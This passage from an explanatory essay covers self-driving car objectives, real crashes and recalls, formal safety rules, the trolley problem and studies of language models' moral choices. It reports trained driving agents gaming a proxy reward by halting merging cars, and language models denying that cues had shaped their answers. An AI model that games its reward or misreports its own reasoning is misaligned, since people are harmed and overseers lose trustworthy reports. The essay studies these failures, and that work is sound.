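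They also suggest expressing every aim in money, so that designers can add them without inventing weights. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. Suppose a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour. Saving ten seconds is then worth about 5.6 cents, the same as avoiding a risk of death of about five in a billion. This at least makes the trade-off explicit. But not everyone who shares the road would accept it, and some other harms are hard to convert into money, such as a passenger's fright when the car brakes late.

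Learning the reward from human drivers would avoid some of this work, but such methods have traditionally learned only the weights, so the designers still choose what to weigh. The designers also have no obvious way to test the learned reward, because they don't know the true reward for driving.

### A car that would not merge

A flawed reward may do little harm while a system is too limited to exploit it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens as the system gets better. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations (road traffic, an epidemic, a video game and insulin treatment for diabetes), trained agents on them, and scored the agents' behaviour on the reward they treated as true.

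In the best-known case, cars on a slip road have to join a motorway. Most of the simulated cars behave like human drivers, and the trained policy controls the acceleration of the others. The aim was a short average journey time, but the policy was trained to maximise average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and kept them there. The motorway traffic no longer had to slow down, so the average speed went up, but the passengers on the slip road never reached their destinations.

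The two averages can diverge. For example, suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and one is on the slip road, each has a kilometre to go, and the simulation lasts five minutes.

| Invented figures | Motorway cars | Slip-road car | Average speed | Average journey time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car merges | 24 m/s | 20 m/s | 23.8 m/s | 42 seconds |
| The car stops | 26 m/s | 0 m/s | 24.8 m/s | at least 51 seconds |

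A stopped car can lower the average speed only by its own share, but it keeps adding to the average journey time until it moves. Many people would probably have approved average speed as a harmless substitute for journey time.

With five of the nine flawed rewards, true performance got worse as the networks got larger. In four of these, the decline was sudden, with a new kind of behaviour appearing at a certain size. A developer who extrapolated from smaller networks would have had no warning that a car controlled by the next larger one would not merge. Pan and colleagues found similar declines when they made agents more capable in other ways, such as training them for longer or letting them control their acceleration more precisely.

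The other four flawed rewards did no such harm as networks grew. In the video game, for instance, larger networks trained to survive while shooting as little as possible also earned higher game scores. Some of the harmful cases are also debatable. In the epidemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because early restrictions are politically damaging, but a public health official might well prefer this approach.

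In most cases, the flawed and true rewards were fairly closely correlated, so a designer who checked the correlation would have been reassured. The exception was the merging case, where the correlation was negative and the check would have alerted the designer to a problem.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each one's actions with those of a trusted policy. In the merging case, their best detector rated a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one 71 per cent of the time, and their worst did so 53 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Every detector did poorly on at least one task.

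### Uber in Tempe

Official reports on serious crashes involving real self-driving cars often describe problems other than a flawed objective. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation of the crash as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

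The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. According to the NTSB, the software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never recognised her as a pedestrian. It kept changing its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and "other". *Blind Spot* explains that each change reset the tracking, so the software had no useful history of her movements and failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. These were faults of perception and prediction, and a better driving score would not have helped the car identify her.

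The software detected the imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, and the car did not brake hard even then. Uber's engineers had worried about false alarms, in which a car brakes violently for nothing, so they had built in a one-second delay. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes this delay, which was meant to give the software time to confirm the danger and the operator time to take over. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the car would only slow gradually and sound a warning. The warning came about 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, according to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*.

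A rough calculation suggests that this delay, caused by a faulty rule, mattered. At 40 miles per hour, a car covers about 21 metres in 1.2 seconds. If the brakes had immediately slowed the car by 7 metres per second every second, it would have reached Herzberg at about 10 miles per hour. Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the speed would have been higher, but still well below the actual speed. The rule allowed hard braking only when it could prevent a collision, not when it could only make one less severe. An objective that penalises every collision equally, however severe, has the same fault.

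The investigators named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and criticised Uber's safety management. They did not find that hitting somebody had raised the car's score. But the delay came from a trade-off between two aims of driving, which Uber's engineers had settled in favour of fewer false alarms, relying on a human operator to compensate for the delay.

### Cruise in San Francisco

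On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but struck her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise explained in its recall filing the following month that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The system was supposed to move the car out of traffic after some kinds of collision, which is often sensible because a car stopped in a live lane may cause another crash. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, and the new software was meant to keep a car stationary after a collision like this one.

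The first fault was therefore in perception. If the software had registered that a person had gone under the front of the car, the existing design should have kept the car still. But the pull-over rule was also flawed. It used clearing the lane as a proxy for making the scene safer, which works only if nobody is under or against the car, and the system didn't have to check this before moving. A human driver who felt a bump just after seeing somebody fall in front of the car would get out and look.

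### Waymo and the school buses

The case closest to a misspecified objective involves Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

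Waymo gave its own explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Then a software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of the way.

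The car's predictions triggered the behaviour, but its priorities were also in the wrong order. Even if a car really is blocking a school bus, it should stay stopped while children may be crossing. The software could rank consideration for the bus above staying stopped. This had done no visible harm with the old predictions, so testing on them would probably not have exposed the problem.

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and said the repaired software no longer prioritized moving out of the way over staying stopped. All the affected cars had the repair by 17 November 2025. A week later, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the regulator to Waymo, cited 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating when children were getting on and off buses, which would have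 avoided the problem without anyone having to find the right order of priorities.

In a later incident, on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past with the stop arms still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this account and adds that six vehicles passed the bus in all, so human drivers did no better. The investigation is still open, but on this evidence the car's priorities were right and it acted on a wrong answer from the remote worker.

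In November 2026, the regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the repair had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). But the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months, so most incidents could fall after the repair even if they had become rarer. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total is not public, and reports Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March. The regulator has not yet established what caused the later incidents. They may have little to do with the original fault, which seems to be true of the one on 12 January.

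### Formal safety rules

One engineering approach to these problems is to handle safety with separate rules instead of including it in the objective. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who proposed the distinction between strategic and agnostic misalignment, also developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) at the driving-technology company Mobileye. RSS is a set of mathematical rules for keeping a car from causing a crash. The rest of the software can use any planning method, and a separate layer intervenes when the car enters a situation the rules define as dangerous.

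The best-known rule sets the smallest safe gap behind another car:

gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u is the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes a time ρ to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at a rate a until then. After that, it brakes at a rate of at least b, while the car in front brakes at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

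Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres per hour, and the response time is one second. If a is 2, b is 4 and B is 8 metres per second squared, the gap is

20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

If the assumptions hold, the car behind will not hit the one in front, even if the front car brakes as hard as its limit allows. The car behind cannot accept a smaller gap for any gain in progress or comfort, which is an advantage over a weighted sum.

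The designers still have to judge how much caution is enough. If they assume the car behind will brake at 8 metres per second squared instead of 4, the required gap falls to about 26 metres. The larger gap is safer in an emergency, but other drivers will keep moving into it, and the car will have to drop back each time.

RSS also assumes that the car perceives its surroundings correctly, so it could not have corrected the labels in Tempe. And it covers only responsibility for crashes, which is one part of driving well. A car might keep every required distance and still break the law by driving slowly past a stopped school bus. Abouelazm and colleagues found no leading reinforcement learning system for driving with RSS built into its reward.

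### Ranked rulebooks

A rulebook covers more of what people want from a driver. It is a set of rules ranked by priority, each with a measure of how badly a plan breaks it. The software looks for the plan that least violates the more important rules. Designers can give two rules equal priority or leave the order between them unspecified.

A rulebook for the delivery van might contain these rules, with the most important first:

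1. Keep at least a metre from other vehicles.
2. Do not wait behind an obstacle for more than 30 seconds.
3. Stay on your own side of the centre line.

Squeezing past the van breaks the rule about distance, and waiting for its driver breaks the rule about delay. The car goes round because that breaks only the rule about the centre line, which ranks lowest of the three. Anyone can read the list and see why the car chose this, which is hardly possible with a set of weights. If a regulator thought the centre line mattered more than delay, the designers could swap those two rules and the car would wait.

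Waymo's repair was a change of this kind, since it put remaining stopped for a school bus above keeping out of other vehicles' way. Each rule is reasonable, but they conflicted and the software gave priority to the wrong one. Designers have to foresee such conflicts or discover them once the cars are on the road. Abouelazm and colleagues report that rulebooks have worked in driving software with only a few critical rules, and that designers can learn some of the order from data. A full set of rules for city driving would contain a great many pairs to put in the right order.

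Ranking can also be too rigid. If the distance rule always treated more room as better, the car would wait as long as it took to gain another centimetre. The one-metre limit prevents this, but somebody had to choose that threshold, just as they would in a strict order of aims. A rulebook also can't correct false information. Even with a perfect ranking, the car will drive past a school bus if its query about the bus returns a false "No".

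### Stopping for a plastic bag

A car can also fail by being too careful. Suppose a plastic bag blows across a busy road and the car brakes hard. If the driver behind hits it, under RSS that driver would normally be at fault for following too closely. If the score counts only crashes that are the car's own fault, the car will still score perfectly, even though its braking may have endangered its passengers and the driver behind.

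The trade-off is difficult because harmless objects are so much more common than dangerous ones. Imagine 1,000 unclear objects in the road, of which one is dangerous. A detector that catches 99 per cent of dangers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless objects will cause about 20 needless emergency stops for each real danger it catches. The engineers can make it less sensitive, so that it flags only 0.1 per cent of harmless objects. That leaves about one needless stop, but the detector may now catch only 90 per cent of the dangers, and miss ten times as many as before. (The figures are invented, but any imperfect detector involves a choice like this.)

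Uber added a one-second delay to reduce needless stops. A better sensor or classifier would reduce both needless stops and missed dangers, which no change to the reward can do. Until then, the designers have to decide how many needless stops to accept for each real danger caught, and a reward that leaves out needless stops doesn't help them decide.

Water on the road raises the same difficulty. In May 2026, Waymo filed another recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), because its cars might slow down but not stop when they detected a flooded lane that could be impassable. The fault affected faster roads, where stopping unnecessarily for a large puddle is most dangerous because the car could be hit from behind. But a car that only slows down may drive into deep water.

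## What is the trolley problem, and what did surveys about self-driving cars find?

Most trade-offs in driving are between small risks, such as stopping needlessly and missing a danger. The trolley problem is an extreme case in which someone will certainly die and the choice only determines who. Philosophers invented it for a different purpose, decades before anybody had to program a car.

### A runaway tram and an argument about abortion

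The trolley problem comes from *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, an essay by the British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967). The essay examines a doctrine that Catholic writers used to decide which operations a doctor may perform on a pregnant woman. According to the doctrine, it is sometimes permissible to cause a death that one foresees but does not intend, even where it would be wrong to intend the same death as a goal or as a means. The doctrine therefore allows a surgeon to remove a woman's womb, foreseeing that the fetus will die, but not to crush the fetus's skull to save a woman who would otherwise die in labour.

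The doctrine is hard to judge from these examples because people also disagree about whether a fetus has the rights of an adult. Foot therefore looked for parallel cases involving adults. In one, the driver of a runaway tram can only choose which of two narrow tracks it takes. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and the tram will kill anyone in its way. In another, rioters hold five hostages and demand that a judge find the culprit for a crime. The judge doesn't know who did it, and can save the five only by framing an innocent man and having him executed.

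In both cases, one person would die instead of five. Foot thought it was clear that the driver should steer towards the one man, while most people would be appalled if the judge framed somebody.

The doctrine of double effect can account for the difference. The driver does not need the man on the track to die. If the man clung to the side of the tunnel and survived, the driver would not get out and kill him with a crowbar. But the judge needs a death, so if the condemned man survived the hanging, the judge would have to kill him some other way.

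Foot had once found this convincing, but she came to prefer the explanation that negative duties, such as not injuring others, are generally stricter than positive duties to help them. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to injure one person to help five, and a duty to help does not normally justify that.

She supported this with a case in which the two explanations lead to different conclusions. A hospital can save five patients by making a certain gas, but this will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, who cannot be moved. Nobody intends the sixth patient's death or needs it to save the five, so the doctrine gives no reason to object. Foot thought that making the gas would still be wrong, because it injures one person to help others.

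She then returned to abortion. In the hardest case, the mother will die unless the surgeon kills the child, but the child could be delivered safely after her death. Foot wrote that a strict parallel with adults might support the Catholic conclusion that the surgeon may not intervene, though for a different reason. But many people do not give a fetus the rights of an adult, and she did not argue for or against their view.

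The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe questioned whether one must always help the greater number, in a reply that followed Foot's essay in the *Oxford Review*. Suppose a doctor gives a scarce drug to one patient who needs all of it, instead of to five who each need a fifth. None of the five can say the doctor owed him the drug, so Anscombe could not see whom the doctor had wronged. Surveys about self-driving cars later found strong support for saving the greater number, but Anscombe's question is whether people are right to insist on it.

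### The bystander and the footbridge

Judith Jarvis Thomson, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the trolley problem its name. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) described a version in which the driver has fainted. A bystander sees the trolley heading for five workmen and can throw a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Thomson thought it morally permissible for the bystander to throw the switch.

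This is a problem for Foot's explanation. A bystander who does nothing fails to help the five but injures nobody. Throwing the switch therefore means injuring one person to help five others, which is what the judge may not do.

In Thomson's footbridge case, the trolley is again heading for five workmen, and a very large man is leaning over the railing of a bridge above the track. Pushing him off would stop the trolley and save the five. Everybody Thomson asked said pushing him would be wrong, although one person would die to save five, as in the switch case.

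One natural explanation is that pushing the man uses him as a means, while the bystander at the switch doesn't use anyone, because the five would be just as safe if the side track were empty. Thomson rejected this explanation with a case in which the side track loops back towards the five and the man on it is large enough to stop the trolley. The bystander now needs him to be there, but Thomson could not believe that a bit of extra track made such a moral difference.

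Her own explanation is that a person may save the five by making the thing that already threatens them threaten one person instead, provided that the means of doing so do not themselves infringe that person's rights. Throwing the switch meets both conditions. If the trolley somehow missed the man on the side track, the bystander would have done him no wrong. Pushing a man off a bridge fails the second condition, because it wrongs him even if he lands unhurt. Making the hospital gas is wrong because the fumes are a new danger.

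Thomson admitted that she was unsure why redirecting an existing threat should be an exception. She later decided that she had been wrong to reject Foot's solution, according to *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, an article that argues against her later view. So the contrast between the switch and the footbridge has produced no agreed theory, but it does show that most people's judgements depend on how a death comes about as well as on how many people die.

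### From the switch to the software

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), who applied the trolley problem to self-driving cars, were more interested in what the public would accept. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* describes three emergencies. In one, a car can hit several pedestrians or swerve into one passer-by. In another, it can hit one pedestrian or swerve and kill its own passenger. The third is the same as the second, but with several pedestrians.

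A human driver in such an emergency has a fraction of a second to react, while a programmer can decide months earlier what every car running the software will do. Bonnefon and colleagues expected even very unlikely emergencies to occur once millions of these cars were on the road. They also argued that the software needs a rule for such emergencies even if they never occur. Whether a driving system ever faces such a clear choice is a separate question.

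A self-driving car that stays on course hits people itself, so it is closer to Foot's tram driver than to Thomson's bystander. On Foot's account, it should do the least injury. This avoids much of the puzzle about killing and letting die, but it creates a commercial problem that the tram case lacks, because the least harmful choice may kill the customer riding in the car.

### A car for other people to buy

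Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys between June and November 2015, with about 1,900 people in the United States. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. The results appeared in *Science* in 2016.

In a survey of 182 people, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another survey, of 451 people, 23 per cent approved of the sacrifice when it would save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved.

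People were much less keen on owning such a car. The researchers asked 259 people to imagine riding with somebody else, in particular a family member. They still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the morality scale. But when they rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, from 1 to 100, the median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them.

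Another 267 people divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car. They gave a car that would kill its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but only 33 as a car to buy.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Everyone may agree that fewer people would die if all cars minimised deaths, but each buyer has a reason to choose a car that puts its passengers first. Governments often deal with such dilemmas by making the better behaviour compulsory, as with some vaccinations. Among the 376 people asked about this, average support for a legal requirement was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it.

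A well-meant regulation could therefore increase deaths by delaying self-driving cars. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, that self-driving cars would reduce this to 100, and that a rule requiring the cars to sacrifice passengers where necessary would reduce it to 99. If the rule delayed the cars by a year, 900 more people would die, and the rule would take 900 years to save that many.

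The gap between approving and buying appeared in several of the surveys, so it is probably not a fluke of one question. Whether it would affect sales is much less certain. The surveys asked people to picture their own deaths, and sometimes a relative's, just before asking whether they would buy the car, which no car dealer would do. Bonnefon and colleagues also warned that their results came from the very beginning of a public debate and might not last. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) similarly cautions against drawing early conclusions from such surveys because they may not reflect the real situation.

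Later research supports the idea that people's answers depend on where they imagine themselves. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes a virtual-reality study by Kallioinen and colleagues in which some people saw an imminent accident from inside the car and others saw it from a pedestrian's viewpoint. Those in the car were less willing to send it off a cliff. But this self-protective bias was limited, and in one of the experiments it appeared only when serious harm to the passenger seemed likely.

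### Forty million decisions

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan then joined a larger group that wanted to compare many more kinds of victim in many more countries. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes the game-like website they built for this. Each scenario showed a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. One group would die if the car stayed on course, and another if it swerved. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred.

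A computer program put the scenarios together. Each group had between one and five members, chosen from 20 characters that included a baby in a pushchair, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. A session consisted of 13 scenarios. One was entirely random, and the other 12 tested each of six comparisons twice:

- men and women
- younger and older people
- fitter and less fit people
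- people of higher and lower social status
- humans and pets
- larger and smaller groups

The program also varied which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This gave about 26 million possible scenarios. Between June 2016 and December 2017, some 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

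For each comparison, Awad and colleagues calculated a difference in probability. For age, it is

P(a character survives, if young) − P(a character survives, if old)

averaged over everything else that varied. A result of 0 means no overall preference and a result of 1 means that people always saved the young. The actual figure was 0.49, which is what one would get if people saved the younger group about three times in four.

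The strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People had weaker preferences for saving pedestrians over passengers, and for saving women, the fit, people of higher status, and pedestrians who were crossing legally. When the researchers compared single characters, people were most likely to save the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman, and slightly less likely to save criminals than dogs.

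The weakest of the nine preferences in the Moral Machine survey was for letting the car stay on course instead of swerving. Only this comparison comes close to the question that puzzled Foot and Thomson, which was what one may do to save people, because most of the others were about whom to save.

Awad and colleagues also grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their answers were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some countries with French influence. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets, and a strong preference for saving women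 and fit people.

Some differences between countries correlated with social conditions. People in countries with greater economic inequality were more inclined to spare high-status characters, and people in countries with a stronger rule of law were less willing to spare jaywalkers. These correlations are between national averages, and the researchers did not try to establish the causes.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. They found the same general pattern in every country, though its strength varied substantially. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports seven smaller studies in the United States and Denmark, modelled on the Moral Machine, with more than 12,000 decisions. One was a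 controlled laboratory experiment, a useful check on results from a public website. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, had people drive a virtual car. The drivers generally spared the greatest number of virtual people, with little influence from other factors. The preference for saving more lives therefore does not depend on one website, although the deaths in all these studies were imaginary.

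### What the survey could not measure

The people who used the Moral Machine were not a representative sample. They chose to visit the website, and most were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. A large sample does not correct this, because adding more visitors of the same kind would give the same skewed result.

Awad and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers should not treat the data as decisive. In its support, they note that the clusters of countries resemble those found in other research on culture. They also reweighted the American answers to match the population's sex, age, income and education. The direction and order of the preferences stayed the same, except for the weak preference between passengers and pedestrians. This is fairly reassuring, but reweighting can't correct for other differences between people who choose to play a game about fatal crashes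 and people who don't.

A more serious weakness may be that visitors had to pick one of two outcomes and could not answer that the car should ignore a person's sex or status. Visitors who believed this could still follow a neutral rule, such as "let the car always go onward", which Awad and colleagues mention. Because the program randomly selected who was in the car's path, visitors who followed that rule would on average save as many men as women.

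But the results cannot distinguish people who are indifferent from people who object to the comparison on principle. Suppose 10 per cent of visitors always save women, and the other 90 per cent think sex should make no difference, so they save men and women equally often. The average preference for women would then be 0.1, about the size of the real one. It would look like a worldwide preference for saving women, even though nine in ten people wanted the car to treat both sexes alike. The real answers may not have split this way, but the published average does not rule it out.

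The outcomes were also certain. Awad and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic but say they needed the simplification to keep the project manageable. Foot had remarked in 1967 that the man on the narrow track would hardly ever be certain to die. Suppose a car can either brake in its lane, leaving each of five pedestrians with a 10 per cent chance of dying, or swerve, with an 80 per cent chance of killing one passer-by. The expected number of deaths is 0.5 if it brakes and 0.8 if it swerves, so a car designed to minimise deaths should stay in its lane, even though that puts more people at risk.

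Uncertainty also changes what people say they want. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reviews research in which people preferred a car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not that produced the best outcome. Many Moral Machine respondents might also have chosen this if the cars in its scenarios had been able to brake.

Finally, the survey gave people information that a car would not have. It identified characters as executives, criminals or homeless people with complete certainty, but cameras and radar cannot detect a criminal record. Software can fail at much simpler distinctions, as in Tempe, where Uber's system never recognised Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. Awad and colleagues also acknowledge that assuming certainty was a simplification. The assumption matters less for the preference for saving more lives, because a car can at least try to count people.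 The preferences about status, whatever one thinks of them morally, are of little use as instructions to a car.

### Putting the same scenarios to language models

Researchers have since given the scenarios to language models, partly because the car industry is exploring using such models in driving systems. Takemoto (2024) tested four models in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*. Like people, the models generally preferred to spare humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but they tended to be more uncompromising.

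*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) extended this to 52 models. The GPT-4 models favoured humans over pets by more than 0.9, whereas people favoured humans by about 0.6. Updates could reverse a preference. Early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers over pedestrians by 0.7, and a later version favoured pedestrians by the same amount. People favour pedestrians by about 0.1. A carmaker that relied on such a model could therefore change whom its cars protect by installing a routine update.

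Larger models tend to answer more like people, but the improvement with size is slow. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compared 75 models and settings by measuring how far each one's nine preferences were from the human averages. The distance was roughly proportional to the model's size raised to the power −0.10. A model ten times as large was therefore about 21 per cent closer to people, and by this formula, halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer, especially among smaller models.

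However, being close to the human average is a questionable goal. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models in 107 languages and found few that closely matched human preferences. Most did no worse in languages with fewer speakers. GPT-4o Mini was the furthest from the human answers, partly because it made the same choice nearly every time. For instance, it always saved humans over animals, while people sometimes saved the animals. By this measure, a car that occasionally hit a person to spare a dog could score better than one that never did. Jin and colleagues say the human answers describe what people chose and do not prescribe what a machine should do.

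It is also doubtful whether some of these models have stable preferences. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated Takemoto's original test on Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and got nearly identical results. But when they changed only the labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", almost all of the model's preferences reversed, and it nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. The original scenarios had also distributed the characters unevenly between the two labels, so a bias toward one label could look like a moral preference. The other models that Oh and Demberg tested were also sensitive to small changes in wording.

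In many of the invalid answers, the model said it could not choose because both cases involved people's deaths. Oh and Demberg consider this a good response in principle, but they had to discard it because their method, like the website, counts only answers that choose a victim.

Newer models can still change their choices for poor reasons. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) tested five families of models on choices about which of two groups to save, none of which involved cars. They added a short cue to the question, usually one sentence, such as a remark that the user would be happy if the model favoured one group. The cues shifted the models' choices by 15 percentage points on average, while just repeating the question shifted them by about 1 point.

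Of the statistically significant shifts, nearly 18 per cent went in the opposite direction to the cue. Blandfort and colleagues then asked models about a sample of their answers from this test and a similar one on social bias. In 78 per cent of the cases where a cue had backfired, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had any effect.

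## Does a driving system ever face a trolley problem?

In the surveys' scenarios, a car can take either of two paths and can predict with certainty who will die on each. None of the real crashes and recalls described earlier involved such a choice.

A handful of incidents can't show that trolley problems never arise on the road, so philosophers and engineers have argued about whether they could, and whether thinking about them helps anyone design a car.

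### Why braking usually wins

Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reports two arguments that cars will not face trolley cases. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car going too fast to avoid a crash is also going too fast to make a meaningful choice about it. Rebecca Davnall argues that if the car is working normally and somebody is within its stopping distance, the safest response is always to brake hard without swerving.

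A rough calculation supports Davnall. Tyres have limited grip, and whatever grip a car uses for turning it can't use for stopping. Suppose a car is doing 50 kilometres per hour when somebody steps out 10 metres ahead, and its tyres can change its velocity by 7 metres per second every second. If it brakes fully, it hits the pedestrian at about 26 kilometres per hour. If it uses all its grip to steer, it moves about 1.8 metres sideways by the time it reaches the pedestrian. That might just be enough to miss them, but the car would hit anybody in the next lane at nearly full speed. Braking is usually the best option, and the thought experiment leaves it out because a runaway trolley has no brakes.

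There are exceptions. The philosopher Geoff Keeling describes a self-driving car on a two-lane bridge when a bus swerves into its lane. The car can either brake and hit the bus or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. A car's brakes can also fail, as they do in the Moral Machine's scenarios.

The philosopher S. J. Beard points out in *The problem with the trolley problem* that brake failure frees the trolley driver from blame for the deaths that would follow if he did nothing. But a self-driving car has to monitor its own condition, and somebody has to decide what risk of failure is acceptable and when the car should pull over and call for help. The most important decisions will probably have been made months before a car with no brakes heads toward two groups of pedestrians.

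### Planning with partial information

In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) expected most driving systems to make decisions using something like a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of situations, the actions available in each, the chance that an action leads to each possible next situation, and a reward. It suits chess because the whole board is visible. The partially observable version suits driving because a car can't detect what is behind a parked van or what a pedestrian is thinking, and its sensor readings are always slightly out of date.

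In a POMDP, the software therefore assigns a probability to each situation it might be in. These probabilities are called its belief. It updates the belief with each new observation and uses its policy to choose an action based on that belief. The aim is still to maximize expected total reward over time. Roff compares this to being tired with a paper to finish. A nap would be pleasant immediately, but she would get more sleep in total by drinking coffee, finishing the paper and going to bed early.

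In an invented example, a woman is standing at the kerb, and the driving software puts the chance that she will step out at 20 per cent. Then she leans forward, which people do 60 per cent of the time when they are about to step out and 20 per cent of the time when they are waiting. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she will step out rises to 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.16), or about 43 per cent.

Easing off now would carry a penalty of 3 points for lost progress. If the car carries on and she steps out, it will have to brake hard, which carries a penalty of 10. Before she leaned forward, the expected penalty for carrying on was 2 points, so that was the better choice. Now it is 4.3, so the car eases off. A fraction of a second later it has a new observation and chooses again.

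The trolley problem replaces this sequence with one choice between two certain outcomes. If the car in the example ever had to hit somebody, it would be largely because of how its designers had set the 3 and the 10.

Roff also doubts that a learning system could be trained on dilemmas. It would need hundreds or thousands of them to practise on, and learning by trial and error means making mistakes. She mentions researchers at Carnegie Mellon University who let a drone crash more than 11,500 times to teach it to navigate. Training cars this way would endanger pedestrians. A simulator would remove the danger, but somebody would still have to score each outcome, which would require already having the answer to the dilemma.

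Another of her arguments, that the problem disappears whether cars go by numbers or by rights, is less convincing. If only numbers matter, she writes, the car should save the five. If cars have to respect rights, they may not kill anyone, whatever the numbers. But Foot and Thomson took rights and duties seriously, and both still thought it permissible in some cases to steer towards the one.

Roff's main point applies to any car that acts repeatedly on incomplete information, as every self-driving car does, so it doesn't depend on her prediction about POMDPs. Solving a POMDP exactly takes far too much computing for a busy street, as she acknowledges, so engineers have to approximate.

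### Intention and fault

Beard's objection is more philosophical. On Beard's reading, Foot was asking whether intentionally harming somebody is worse than allowing harm to happen. Beard argues that machines have no intentions, so the distinction can't apply to them, and that the trolley problem holds little interest without it.

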